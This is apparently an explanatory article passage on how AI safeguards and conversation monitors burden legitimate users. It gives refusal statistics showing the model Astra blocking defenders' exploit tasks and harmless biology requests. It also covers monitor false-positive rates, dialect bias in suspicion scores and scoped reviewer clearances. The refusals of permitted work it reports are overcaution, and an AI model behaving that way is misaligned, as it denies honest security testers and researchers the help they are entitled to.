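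The restrictions can be severe for security professionals. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is real. Astra completed only 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks that asked for such an exploit under standard safeguards, compared with 92% under the safeguards for verified defenders.

Biologists have a similar problem, because OpenAI's safeguards restrict some ordinary-sounding laboratory help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 83% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. If harmless requests are thousands of times more common than harmful ones, most of the extra refusals will affect honest researchers.

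Some people may attract more flags because of how they write. Gabani cites an audit in which language models rated sentences in African American English as more toxic than the same sentences in standard American English. A monitor built on such a model could show the same bias in its suspicion scores.

The same person can be falsely flagged repeatedly. At TurnGate's false-positive rate of 17%, a security tester with ten suspicious-looking conversations in a week has about an 84% chance of being interrupted at least once. A stateful monitor can make this worse if it treats each false flag as further evidence against the account.

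A provider can reduce the problem by recording that a reviewer has found the work lawful, so that the same activity doesn't raise the same alarm again. The record should cover only the work the reviewer checked, such as tests on one client's systems until the contract ends. Otherwise, an attacker could do honest work, pass a review and then misuse the cleared account.
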